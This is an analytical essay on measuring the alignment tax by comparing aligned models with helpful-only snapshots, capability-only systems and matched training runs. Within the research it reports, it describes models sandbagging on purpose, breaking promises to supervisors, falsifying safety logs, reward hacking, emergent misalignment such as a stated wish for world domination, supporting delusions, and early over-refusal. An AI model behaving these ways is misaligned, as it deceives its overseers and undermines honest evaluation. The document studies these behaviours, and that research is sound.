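By this formula, the helpful and harmless model was 42 points ahead of the writers and the helpful-only model was 7 points ahead. The 35-point gap implies that the aligned model would win about 55% of direct comparisons, whereas crowdworkers preferred the helpful-only model in their own conversations. Bai and colleagues suspected that the results differed because the writers' prompts were different, and many did strike them as "softball questions". The method of choosing answers may also have contributed a little. For each prompt, they generated 17 answers, ranked them with a reward model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and used the median one.

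The loss of helpfulness also depended on the training recipe. Many earlier versions of the aligned model gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness, which a model can achieve just by declining to answer, and they partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts. The harmlessness data was also limited because crowdworkers had picked the worst answers, so the models learned what to avoid but not how to respond well to a harmful request. Better data might have produced the same safety with less loss of helpfulness.

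Model size also seemed to matter. When the researchers gave the harmlessness judgments ten times as much weight, the reward model's accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% at 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% at 52 billion. This suggests that larger models can learn both aims with less conflict, although the evidence comes from the model that scores answers, not the assistant that writes them.

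Even this baseline had some exposure to harmlessness, because before RLHF all the models learned to imitate a model given an alignment prompt like Askell and colleagues'. The effect was probably small, since the helpful-only models were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than the others.

### How developers use helpful-only snapshots

Companies now build helpful-only models mostly to find out how dangerous a system could be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports tests on several snapshots, or versions saved at different points in training. Some had broad safety training, while others were helpful-only models "where safeguards and other harmlessness training were removed". "Removed" could mean that the training was left out or that it was reversed, and the difference matters when measuring an alignment tax.

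Refusals would spoil a test of whether a model can help make a weapon, because a model that declines to answer looks the same as one that doesn't know. Anthropic therefore ran its automated tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk on several helpful-only snapshots as well as the final model, and reported the highest score that any snapshot achieved. Elsewhere, the card gives results for the released model unless it specifies otherwise. A reader who wants to calculate the tax on programming or mathematics needs a helpful-only score on the same test, but Anthropic mainly uses these snapshots for other purposes.

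The weapons tests can't replace ordinary ones. If a helpful-only model scored 80 on planning a biological attack and the released model scored 20, the formula would give a tax of 60 points, even though the developer wanted that loss. Counting such losses would make the measured tax larger the better alignment worked.

Reporting the highest score among several snapshots is a cautious choice for a safety test, but it exaggerates an alignment tax. Suppose five snapshots are equally capable and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of the five will score about 2.3 points above their true average, so comparing it with a single run of an equally capable released model would, on average, show a tax of 2.3 points when there is none. A fair comparison uses one baseline chosen before anyone sees the results, or averages both models over the same number of runs.

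Snapshots also differ in ways unrelated to refusal. Because expert trials take longer to run, Anthropic used a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot for them and relied on automated tests to show that this version had comparable dangerous capabilities. In a separate check of about 200 tasks, the company found eight on which a later snapshot did clearly worse than an earlier one. Refusals explained three, all of them CBRN tasks on which the helpful-only snapshot didn't refuse and scored highly. On two others, both in AI research, the models were already near the top score and could exploit flaws in the scoring. Anthropic attributed one cybersecurity result to a quirk in short contexts and had no clear explanation for the last two, though it thought the cause was harmless. A gap between two snapshots is therefore weak evidence of how much harmlessness training reduces capability until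 someone has read the answers and counted the refusals.

### Defects that bias the tax

Helpful-only models can have problems well beyond a willingness to answer anything. In 2026, researchers tested five of them: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and two modified versions of the open model Qwen. They found several defects, which varied by model.

The helpful-only versions of Sonnet 4.5 and, to a lesser extent, Opus 4.5 still refused some harmful requests. Four of the five models tended to support users who expressed delusions. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jinx, one of the Qwen versions, suggested crimes and said it wanted world domination. Sonnet 4 lapsed much less often, mostly by saying it wanted fewer restrictions. Most of the models also kept helping with harmful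 requests when the developer explicitly told them to refuse, although they could follow other instructions.

The researchers also gave models easy arithmetic along with information suggesting that a high score would interfere with an assigned goal. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 underperformed on purpose much more often than the standard Opus 4.5. The standard model often recognized the situation as a test and rejected it, so part of the difference may come from spotting tests. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their standard versions, or less often.

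Each defect in the helpful-only model changes its score, S(h), and therefore the measured alignment tax. If a defect raises S(h), the measured tax is too high. If it lowers S(h), the measured tax is too low, which can make the performance loss from alignment look smaller than it is or make alignment appear to improve performance when it doesn't.

| Defect in the baseline | Tests on which it matters | Error in the tax |
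|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Questions on sensitive subjects | Too low |
| Deliberate underperformance | Tasks that give the model a reason to fail | Too low |
| Support for delusions | Tests of accuracy or of correcting false claims | Too low |
| Support for delusions | Ratings by users who like agreement | Too high |
| Emergent misalignment | Advice and tasks where harmful answers lose marks | Too low |
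| Ignoring instructions to refuse | Tests of obeying the developer's instructions | Too low |

Leftover refusals are the easiest problem to correct for. In the earlier example, refusals lowered the assistant's score by 1.6 points. If the helpful-only model still refuses 20% of the sensitive questions, the measured drop shrinks by 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.8 points, to half the true figure. A tester can fix this by counting the baseline's refusals and adding back the 0.8 points. Emergent misalignment has no such simple correction, because a tester can't easily tell how a better-behaved version would have answered.

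Most of the errors make the alignment tax look smaller than it is. A company that wants to report a low tax therefore has little reason to improve its helpful-only model, and outsiders should ask how often the baseline refuses and how it behaves on ordinary requests. The defects probably matter much less on a mathematics exam than in open conversation, since the exam gives a model few occasions to flatter anyone or offer criminal advice. They are more likely to distort tests of truthfulness. One experimenter who suppressed a model's refusals by editing its weights reports that it became more likely to repeat common falsehoods on TruthfulQA, even though its internal activity indicated that it still had the right answer. A standard assistant compared with that baseline would seem to gain honesty from alignment because the editing had damaged the baseline.

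The researchers traced many of the problems to crude training against refusal. They trained versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests and saw many of the same failures. Control runs that replaced the harmful examples with harmless data didn't produce serious misalignment, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause.

After character training, which teaches a model a consistent account of what kind of assistant it is, emergent misalignment fell and the models disowned their answers less often when questioned. They also followed instructions to refuse more reliably, but still complied with harmful requests by default. Support for delusions remained common, although the training was meant to reduce it. The versions also trained on invented documents about their character underperformed on purpose significantly more often than the standard models, sometimes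 without any assigned goal.

Character training thus makes the baseline better behaved, but it also gives the baseline training that the assistant never had. For example, the recipe included mathematics problems to preserve general ability. If these raised the helpful-only model's mathematics score, the measured tax on mathematics would be too high.

### Whether safety training wears off

A baseline made by training an aligned model further on helpfulness is only useful if the further training removes the effects of the alignment training. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested this with agents, which are models that carry out tasks using software tools. The agents were tested on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in a simulated environment, where a second model scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness.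 Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that become dangerous if the agent carries them out carelessly.

Plaut used DPO to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on safety, on helpfulness, or on one after the other. Write S for safety training alone, H for helpfulness training alone, and SH for safety followed by helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived is

[Safety(SH) − Safety(H)] / [Safety(S) − Safety(H)].

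A value of 1 means the later helpfulness training removed none of the gain, and 0 means it removed all of it. The average was 0.84 under both training settings, with individual models ranging from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came after helpfulness training instead, almost none of the helpfulness gain survived, with averages of 0.11 and 0.04.

The SH models were also less helpful than the H models, so using SH as the unaligned baseline would understate the tax. Suppose H scores 2.6 for helpfulness, SH scores 1.8 and S scores 1.6 (invented figures). The tax of safety training is then 1.0 against H but only 0.2 against SH.

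Research on chat models has generally found the reverse, that further training easily erodes refusals, sometimes even when the new data is harmless. Plaut presents the agent result as coming from a different setting, not as contradicting that research. The result covers one benchmark and one training method, and Plaut hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. Makers of helpful-only models also often target refusals directly, which this training did not do. All four models had received safety training from their developers before the experiment, so even H had already had some alignment training. They still began with poor safety scores, which suggests that learning to refuse in conversation had done little to make their tool use safer.

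One task shows how the scoring can create a tax. A user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin for a patient but doesn't say how much. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote the existing order, scoring 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. After safety training, the same model asked for the dose and scored 2 for helpfulness and 3 for safety. This is a one-point tax on helpfulness, though most doctors would presumably prefer the question to the guess. Plaut had deliberately excluded safety from the helpfulness score to keep the two measures separate, so careful behavior could count as a loss.

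Across all training runs, gains in safety correlated with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), even when Plaut trained for both at once. The trade-off may still be avoidable, since one of the two evaluators scored OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, well above the four original models on safety and above most of them on helpfulness.

### Publishing both results without releasing the model

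If companies published scores for both versions of a model, outsiders could calculate T(h) themselves. Bowen and colleagues argue for something close to this, though their concern is risk. Results from before the safety measures are added indicate what someone could do after tricking, retraining or stealing the model, while later results show whether the measures work against ordinary misuse. A model that could help build a weapon but reliably refuses might be safe to offer through a controlled service, but publishing its weights would not be safe. Without both sets of results, a government can't distinguish this model from one that lacks the ability.

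A review of company reports available in early 2025 found that developers rarely tested models both with and without safety measures. OpenAI did so for o1, with detailed comparisons on CBRN tasks. Google evaluated the dangerous capabilities of Gemini 1.5 only with safety measures in place. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models but didn't report how often it refused, and Meta described some models as "without guardrails" although they persistently refused requests. Those refusals would have distorted any tax calculated using Meta's models as the baseline. Anthropic's later practice of reporting the highest score from any snapshot also doesn't provide the two scores needed to calculate a tax.

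There are good reasons not to release the helpful-only model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Wider access could also expose trade secrets or ways around a company's safeguards, and supervising it takes staff time. But outside testers who can query a model without refusals can better estimate its most dangerous abilities and how much protection its safeguards provide. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the risk with legal agreements, temporary accounts and interfaces that don't give access to the weights.

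Measuring an alignment tax needs even less access than that. Bowen and colleagues accept that security may justify sharing the details of dangerous-capability tests only with government bodies, but scores on a programming or reading test reveal little that would help an attacker. A developer that already has a helpful-only model could run it and the released model on the same public benchmarks, then publish both models' scores and refusal rates. To check these results, an outside tester would only need to send the models the benchmark questions and read their answers.

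## A hypothetical system built only for capability

A company that compares its assistant with a helpful-only version has usually already paid its safety researchers and waited for them to finish. The comparison leaves out what else the company could have done with that money and time. To include this, the company would have to compare its assistant with the capability-only system, which it would build with the same resources but without using any of them for alignment.

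### Christiano's unaligned benchmark

Paul Christiano described a concrete rival of this kind in 2018. He wanted AI that was aligned and also competitive with unaligned AI, and he found it useful to think about one algorithm at a time. He would work out how the algorithm could cause trouble, then look for a safer variant that was nearly as good, using the original, possibly unaligned algorithm as his benchmark. The gap mattered to him because the further aligned AI falls short, the stronger the competitive pressure on everyone to give up on it and take their chances.

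His example trains three systems side by side. The first chooses actions and learns roughly like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. It searches through possible sequences of actions, then learns to predict the best action the search found. The second predicts what the AI will do and observe, which lets the search simulate consequences. The third predicts how people would score a sequence of actions and observations, and learns from human scores of the sequences that look most promising.

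Christiano thought that with very powerful networks this design could plausibly outcompete humans by a wide margin, but that it was unsafe for two reasons. First, the search selects results that appear good to people, and controlling what the sensors show may be easier than improving the world. Second, many networks with the wrong goals would perform well in training and then behave badly in new situations. A safe version has to fix both problems without adding much overhead. If, hypothetically, it needed 30% more computing to do the same work, the tax would be 30%.

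Naming an algorithm makes the comparison definite, but the gap measures competitive pressure only if careless developers would build that algorithm. The 2018 design has little in common with today's assistants, which start from a network pretrained on text. Christiano kept several benchmarks in mind, and anyone using his method now would need newer ones.

### What stays fixed

The capability-only system is the one a developer would build with the same resources if they chose the algorithm only for capability. "The same resources" could mean the same computing power, data, staff time or release date, and each meaning leads to a different system.

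| Held fixed | What the capability-only developer does |
|---|---|
| Computing | Spends the computing used for alignment on more capability training |
| Data | Uses the same budget for examples, but buys mathematics solutions instead of safety judgments |
| Staff time | Moves safety researchers and labelers to capability work |
| Release date | Spends the months used for alignment on further development |

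If the release date can change, the developer can instead release a similar system earlier, and the tax is the delay. A baseline that includes both the earlier release and the improvements from those same months counts the time twice.

Here *c* is the capability-only system, and *a₀* is again the aligned system with only the alignment work left out. Splitting T(c) as in the opening section gives the direct effect of alignment plus S(c) − S(a₀). The second term is the improvement the freed resources would have produced, and testing a helpful-only model cannot measure it.

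Leike roughly guesses in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, which gives an idea of how much alignment can add to development costs. Suppose that doubling the resources behind a model adds 5 points to its score on some test. (This rate is invented, and real returns vary by test.) Multiplying the resources by *k* then adds 5 × log₂ *k* points.

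If only computing is fixed, the developer gets back the 60 petaflop/s-days of InstructGPT's final reinforcement learning run. Adding them to the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3 improves the score by about 0.1 points. If the developer gets back the whole alignment budget and can spend it as productively as the original money, *k* is between 1.05 and 1.20, and the gain is 0.4 to 1.3 points. If the release date is fixed, the developer also gets back the nine months that alignment took. If better methods double what a given budget can achieve in that time, the gain is 5 points. The gain for the same project therefore ranges from 0.1 to 5 points.

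The budget figure is probably too high for InstructGPT. A developer who cared only about capability would have kept much of the spending, since it produced a model that customers preferred to GPT-3. If the developer kept four-fifths of it, the freed money would be 1–4% of GPT-3's cost and would add less than 0.3 points. Money is also an imperfect measure of what reassigned staff would contribute. A safety researcher who joins a pretraining team may add less than its average member, or may have exactly the skills it needs.

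Larger models complicate the estimate further. The same alignment work takes a smaller share of a larger budget, but Leike points out that a more expensive model also justifies a larger alignment team. He adds that all of the alignment research community's work could count as a development tax on future, far more general AI. He would not count research aimed at such systems as a cost of today's models, which don't need it. That seems right for this baseline too, as long as the estimate still includes the company's own spending on the model.

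### Why nobody builds one

A full test would require a second frontier project, including pretraining, so cost and danger are even stronger deterrents than they are for an ordinary unaligned control.

A company trying to build a system "optimized purely for capability" would have trouble deciding what to build, because the phrase has no single meaning. A developer indifferent to harm would still want a model that follows instructions and finishes its work. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes systems that oversell their work, play down problems and stop early while claiming to have finished. Correcting those behaviors is alignment work by most definitions, and paying customers would demand it anyway.

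Test scores don't separate safety from capability either. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability. A developer could therefore improve its safety scores just by making a bigger model.

One workable rule is to include in the baseline anything that a developer who cared only about capability would have paid for, regardless of who invented it. Under this rule, the baseline includes instruction tuning and excludes most training to refuse dangerous requests. Many cases in between depend on judgment, so two careful people could apply the rule to the same company and get different estimates of the tax.

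### Can the tax be negative?

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) argues that alignment can make a system more capable, and that developers therefore have a selfish reason to adopt it. Its main example is RLHF. It notes that GPT-4 is far more useful than its base model, and that the leading companies all adopted RLHF, probably for competitive reasons. It also suggests that future systems could gain abilities from designs that build in concern for others, though it calls the general idea speculative.

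Another of its examples is OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. The essay credits gains in both safety and capability to rewarding each step of the reasoning. A commenter replied that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it trained o1 that way.

The sharpest objection in the comments concerns RLHF. Raters usually reward helpfulness and harmlessness together. The commenter doubted that capability would suffer if the company told raters to reward only helpfulness, and thought it would probably improve. The essayists replied that RLHF improves both by its nature, and that refusals matter little compared with the difference between GPT-4 and its base model.

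The argument for a negative tax works when the baseline is the base model, but not when it is a capability-only system, because that system's developer could use RLHF too. The essay's evidence that every major company uses RLHF counts against a negative tax here. If companies adopt RLHF for profit, both systems have it, and its benefits cancel out when their performance is compared.

A second commenter made the same point about money. If a lab knows a cheaper way to gain capability than alignment work, spending on alignment incurs a positive tax even if the work improves the model somewhat. The authors replied that an alignment technique may sometimes be the cheapest way to gain capability. A capability-only developer who knew about the technique would then choose it too, so its tax would be zero.

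Whether the tax T(c) can be negative depends on how capable we imagine the developer to be. If *c* is the best-scoring system that the resources could produce, the tax can't be negative, because the developer could always copy the aligned system. But it can be negative if *c* is what a real company would have built, since real companies overlook useful techniques. For example, perhaps nobody would have developed RLHF for language models so soon without researchers who were worried about alignment, though an advantage of that kind lasts only until competitors copy the technique.

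Other replies warned against reading too much into a gain. One pointed out that alignment work could make today's models more useful on average while a safe version of a very advanced AI remained much harder to build than a dangerous one. The authors accepted this. Another gave an example of a positive tax, in which a base model usually refuses to cooperate but occasionally writes brilliant code, perhaps with a hidden backdoor, while an RLHF model reliably writes mediocre code without backdoors. Average scores would favor the RLHF model and hide the lost ability to write brilliant code.

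### Are tradeoffs unavoidable?

The AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes argues that every approach to advanced AI will have "dials" that trade safety against capability. Testing a system before release takes people and computing power away from building the next one. Requiring humans to understand and approve each plan slows the system down. Withholding money, extra computers or open internet access limits both what it can achieve and how much damage it can do. A system that cautiously follows laws and customs will pass up some actions that would have turned out well.

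Byrnes acknowledges that some testing helps capability, because it shows a team what is going wrong. Testing starts to reduce capability only beyond the amount that a purely ambitious developer would choose. Suppose a product would score 70 with no testing, 74 with two months of it and 73 with three months (invented figures). A careful company that tests for three months has a tax of −3 against the untested product and +1 against the capability-only one. The right baseline uses the amount of testing that maximizes capability, which is rarely zero.

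His argument that a tax exists is convincing, but it gives little indication of the tax's size. A dial may reduce performance by a fraction of a percent, and several of his examples would affect speed or the range of permitted actions more than a test score. *There's probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* similarly proposes that for almost any agent that achieves a goal safely, another agent achieves more of it unsafely, but does not establish how much more, or whether anyone could build the second agent with the same resources.

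Byrnes thinks the size of the tax determines how many people will comply. He compares a tax of 0.1% with one of 80%, which many more people would try to evade even with good enforcement. A commenter replied that the lowest tax isn't necessarily best for society and that outsiders also need to be able to check a dial's setting. Byrnes accepted this checkability as a separate advantage.

A simple geometric model shows how both sides can be right about the same training. In *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (2026), safety and capability are two directions in which training can push a model, with an angle α between them, and training can move the model only a limited distance *B*. If *G* is the gain in safety and *C* the change in capability, the best available combinations satisfy

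G = C cos α + sin α √(B² − C²).

The largest possible safety gain comes with a capability change of C = B cos α. When α is 60°, capability rises by 0.5B, so the tax against the starting model is −0.5B. A developer who used the whole distance for capability would have gained B, so the tax against that developer's model is B(1 − cos α), or +0.5B. At 90°, where the tradeoff vanishes according to the paper, safety training leaves capability unchanged, and the tax against the capability-only model is B.

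The model leaves out a lot. *B* limits how far the network moves, not how much money the developer spends, and a developer can often train for safety and capability one after the other. But the model does explain why a negative tax measured against the starting network is weak evidence about the capability-only baseline.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The closest public examples of capability-only systems cover only part of the idea. One is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from the base model DeepSeek-V3-Base by reinforcement learning, with no supervised fine-tuning first (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). For each question in mathematics, programming or logic, the model wrote 16 answers. A program scored them on correctness and the required layout, not on the content of the reasoning, and training favored answers that scored above the average of the 16.

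R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek then built R1, which also learned from readable examples, general writing tasks and human preferences. In the table below, R1-Zero is the baseline. CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

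| Test | R1-Zero | R1 | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 71.5 | 4.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 79.8 | −1.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 65.9 | −15.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 83.3 | −36.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 87.6 | −62.9 |

The taxes on CNMO and GPQA are positive because R1-Zero beats the finished R1 on these hard reasoning tests, even though it is a very narrow system. The loss seems to come from teaching the model to reason readably. An early version of R1, trained on a few thousand conversational examples, scored only 58.0 on CNMO and 66.1 on GPQA. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker reasoning to the small number of examples. Later training recovered part of the loss, and the final stage, which included safety training, didn't lower either score.

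A smaller experiment tested one of the readability measures separately. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with and without a reward for keeping its reasoning in one language. The reward made the reasoning easier for people to read, but it slightly lowered programming scores. Mathematics scores stayed about the same.

R1-Zero can stand in for a model trained only to get checkable answers right. But it is a poor stand-in for a product built only for capability, because a company that wanted capability would also want the 16 extra points in programming and the ability to follow instructions. R1-Zero's training also took 101,000 GPU-hours, while R1's took 41,000 plus 5,000 for creating data and drew on what the company had learned from R1-Zero. The starting point had outside influence too, because the pretraining text included many web pages with answers written by OpenAI's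 models.

R1-Zero cost about $202,000 to train at DeepSeek's assumed rental rate, not counting the base model. So repeating post-training with different goals can be affordable even when repeating the whole project isn't.

### The o3 snapshots

OpenAI has something closer to an unaligned version of a commercial product. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied four snapshots of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken during reinforcement learning that focused on capabilities. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this reinforcement learning was part of o3's own training and came before any safety training.

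Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the snapshots followed developers' intentions or did whatever they believed would earn a high score. They trained two copies of each snapshot on invented documents. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for a programming task.

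A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time. Copies trained on conflicting preferences about programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, also followed the grader's preference more as training went on. The evidence comes from a single run of one model family, and the extra training on false documents might have had side effects. But the results still give a company a good reason not to release a model at this stage.

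A capability-only system could also distort the measured tax. A test that counts only finished tasks would record a kept promise as a failure, much as Plaut's agent lost a point for asking for the metformin dose. The late snapshot's score on such a test could change greatly with its beliefs about the grader, even if its programming skill stayed the same.

The deployed o3 behaved much better than the late snapshot in some tests but worse in at least one. In a scenario that pressed the model to falsify safety logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found misbehavior in 95.2% of runs for the late snapshot and 0.7% for the deployed model. When the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% for the snapshot to 10.8% for the deployed model. A capability test with that incentive would therefore exaggerate the tax, because the deployed model would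 hold back more often.

The snapshots could be a good baseline for the later stages of o3's training if OpenAI published ordinary capability scores for the last snapshot and the finished model. They would still fall short of a capability-only system, because they come from a project that always included alignment and OpenAI didn't give them the staff, computing and months that it later spent on making o3 safe.

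## Matched training runs that leave out the alignment step

A developer with a snapshot from just before safety training, such as OpenAI's last o3 snapshot, can test it directly and can also repeat the later training from it without the alignment step. Comparing this matched run with the aligned model shows how much that step changed the score.

### Building the control

Suppose a company wants to measure how much its refusal training reduces a model's performance. It makes two copies of the same checkpoint, or saved snapshot of the model. It trains the first copy on the planned mixture of refusal examples, mathematics, programming and conversation. For the second copy, it removes the refusal examples or replaces them with an equal amount of neutral data, such as ordinary questions with ordinary answers. It keeps the compute, the training settings and the rest of the data the same, then gives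 both copies the same tests with the same prompts.

Removing the examples and replacing them give slightly different controls. If refusals make up a tenth of the data and the company simply removes them, the control trains for fewer steps, so a difference in scores could come from the amount of training as well as its content. Replacing them keeps the amount equal, but the replacement data must be neutral. If the company uses mathematics problems, the control gets better at mathematics, and the measured tax then includes the value of what the company could have taught instead of refusals, which a comparison with a capability-only system also includes.

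The control matters because further training can change a model's scores whatever the data is about. If *s* is the starting checkpoint, *m* the matched run and *a* the aligned model, then

S(s) − S(a) = [S(s) − S(m)] + [S(m) − S(a)].

The difference between the checkpoint's score and the matched run's is the effect of further training on neutral data. The difference between the matched run's score and the aligned model's is T(m), the tax of the alignment step. Suppose the checkpoint scores 70, the matched run 68 and the aligned model 66 (invented figures). A before-and-after comparison gives a tax of 4 points, but only 2 of them come from alignment. A study of helpful-only models used a control of this kind when it replaced harmful examples with harmless ones.

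Chance also affects training. A random seed determines details such as the order of the examples, so two otherwise identical runs with different seeds get slightly different scores. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of σ and the company trains *n* copies of each kind, the standard error of the tax is σ√(2/n). With σ at 1.5 points, the standard error is about 2.1 points for one run of each kind and 0.95 for five, so a tax of 1 point would be hard to detect even with five of each.

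### Why the taxes of single steps don't add up

A matched run measures a marginal tax, the effect of adding one step to everything else the developer does. The comparison of InstructGPT with GPT-3 instead covered all of post-training. A current assistant may be trained with filtered pretraining data, refusal examples and reinforcement learning for safety. If the control leaves out only the reinforcement learning, any loss from the other two lowers both models' scores and doesn't show up in the measured tax.

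Leaving out one alignment step at a time and adding up the measured taxes doesn't give the total tax. Suppose a model would score 80 with no alignment, 77 with either of two steps alone and 76 with both. Leaving out one step raises the score from 76 to 77, so each step has a marginal tax of 1 point. These add up to 2 points, but the full tax is 4. The sum is too low because both steps mostly damage the same skill, so the second does little further harm. If the steps interfered with each other, the sum could be too high. A run that leaves out both steps gives their total tax, but testing every combination of ten steps would take 1,024 runs.

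The marginal tax is still the right figure for deciding whether to keep a step, because the developer plans to keep the others.

### The last stage of DeepSeek-R1

Developers sometimes publish scores from several stages of training, which can look like a matched comparison. *DeepSeek-R1* gives results for three intermediate versions and the finished model. Accuracy on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, fell from 66.9% in the last intermediate version to 63.7% in the finished R1, a tax of 3.2 points. DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, scored 68.0%, so the tax against that baseline is 4.3 points.

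Safety training is one possible cause. In this stage, DeepSeek used a safety reward model it had trained on 106,000 prompts with answers labeled safe or unsafe. But the 3.2 points are the combined effect of the whole stage, which also rewarded correct mathematics and code, helpful answers, and reasoning in a single language. The stage lasted 1,700 steps, and the general prompts and preference rewards came in only during the last 400.

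A general loss of knowledge seems unlikely, because over the same stage accuracy rose from 86.4% to 91.8% on C-Eval, a multiple-choice exam in Chinese, and from 24.9% to 30.1% on the English SimpleQA. Refusals would fit this pattern. A model that had become cautious about certain subjects in China could lose marks on open questions about them and still do well on an exam, but the stage scores alone aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

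DeepSeek could easily set up a matched run because it had sorted its general prompts into a safety dataset and a helpfulness dataset. It could restart from the last intermediate version and use only the helpfulness prompts. However, DeepSeek found that long training with its helpfulness reward model led to reward hacking, in which a model earns higher rewards without doing better work. In one run, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces programming problems fell. Extra helpfulness prompts could therefore lower the control's score and make the tax from safety training look too small.

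### Safety training on reasoning models

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured a much larger loss. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, separately on two safety datasets, making five passes over 1,000 examples each time. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful question with the same brief thought, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a refusal. SafeChain contains long reasoning that varies with the question. They then tested the models on mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH500) and science (GPQA), and measured how often the models gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful prompts.

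| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B, after reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

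Measured against the reasoning model, the average tax is 30.91 points for DirectRefusal and 7.09 for SafeChain. Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off between reasoning and safety seems unavoidable when developers train for one after the other. The SafeChain paper had reported that its data could improve reasoning on some tests, but here the data lowered all three scores. The AIME result is the least certain because the contest has only 30 questions, so a 10-point loss is three questions.

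If the baseline is the model before reasoning training, DirectRefusal's tax falls to 8.27 points and SafeChain's falls to −15.55. Both drop by 22.64 points, the amount reasoning training had added to the average.

The reasoning model is the better baseline for a developer deciding whether to add safety training. The earlier model is useful for judging whether reasoning training and safety training together improved on what the developer already had. Compared with the earlier model, the SafeChain model reasons much better but gives harmful answers nearly twice as often, while the DirectRefusal model is very safe but reasons worse. The earlier model is a poor *unaligned* baseline because it gave far fewer harmful answers than the reasoning model made from it.

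Neither baseline isolates the effect of learning to refuse, because Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune another copy on neutral data. Five passes over a thousand examples with the same one-line thought might teach a model to reason less, whatever the examples are about. A matched control could use a thousand harmless questions, each with a one-line thought and an ordinary answer. If that training lowered the average by 20 points, refusals would account for only about 11 points of the 31-point drop. The control would have needed little compute, since a DirectRefusal run took about ten minutes on eight GPUs.

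The researchers repeated the GPQA test with two more reasoning models, DeepSeek32B and LIMO32B. The table gives the tax against both baselines and the change in harmful answers, in percentage points, compared with the reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | Safety data | Tax against the reasoning model | Tax against Qwen-32B-instruct | Change in harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | DirectRefusal | 23.24 | 5.05 | −59.6 |
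| s1.1-32B | SafeChain | 7.07 | −11.12 | −29.6 |
| DeepSeek32B | DirectRefusal | 15.16 | 0.00 | −44.4 |
| DeepSeek32B | SafeChain | 1.01 | −14.15 | −8.6 |
| LIMO32B | DirectRefusal | 14.64 | 5.55 | −28.3 |
| LIMO32B | SafeChain | 8.08 | −1.01 | +1.0 |

SafeChain training lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8 points without making the model any safer. Because safety didn't improve, the loss probably comes from the fine-tuning itself, which a neutral control would detect. Huang and colleagues print a similar example, in which s1.1-32B was asked for a Spanish swear word and worked out the right one. After SafeChain training, it still didn't refuse, but it no longer found the answer.

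DeepSeek32B lost only about 1 point with SafeChain. The researchers suggest this is because SafeChain's reasoning came from a related DeepSeek model, so the examples resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote. But its harmful answers also fell by less than 9 points. Qwen-32B-instruct may also be the wrong baseline for measuring DeepSeek32B's tax. Huang and colleagues say that all three reasoning models came from that assistant, but *DeepSeek-R1* lists DeepSeek32B's starting point as Qwen2.5-32B, without "Instruct" in the name. If DeepSeek's list is right, DeepSeek32B did not come from Qwen-32B-instruct.

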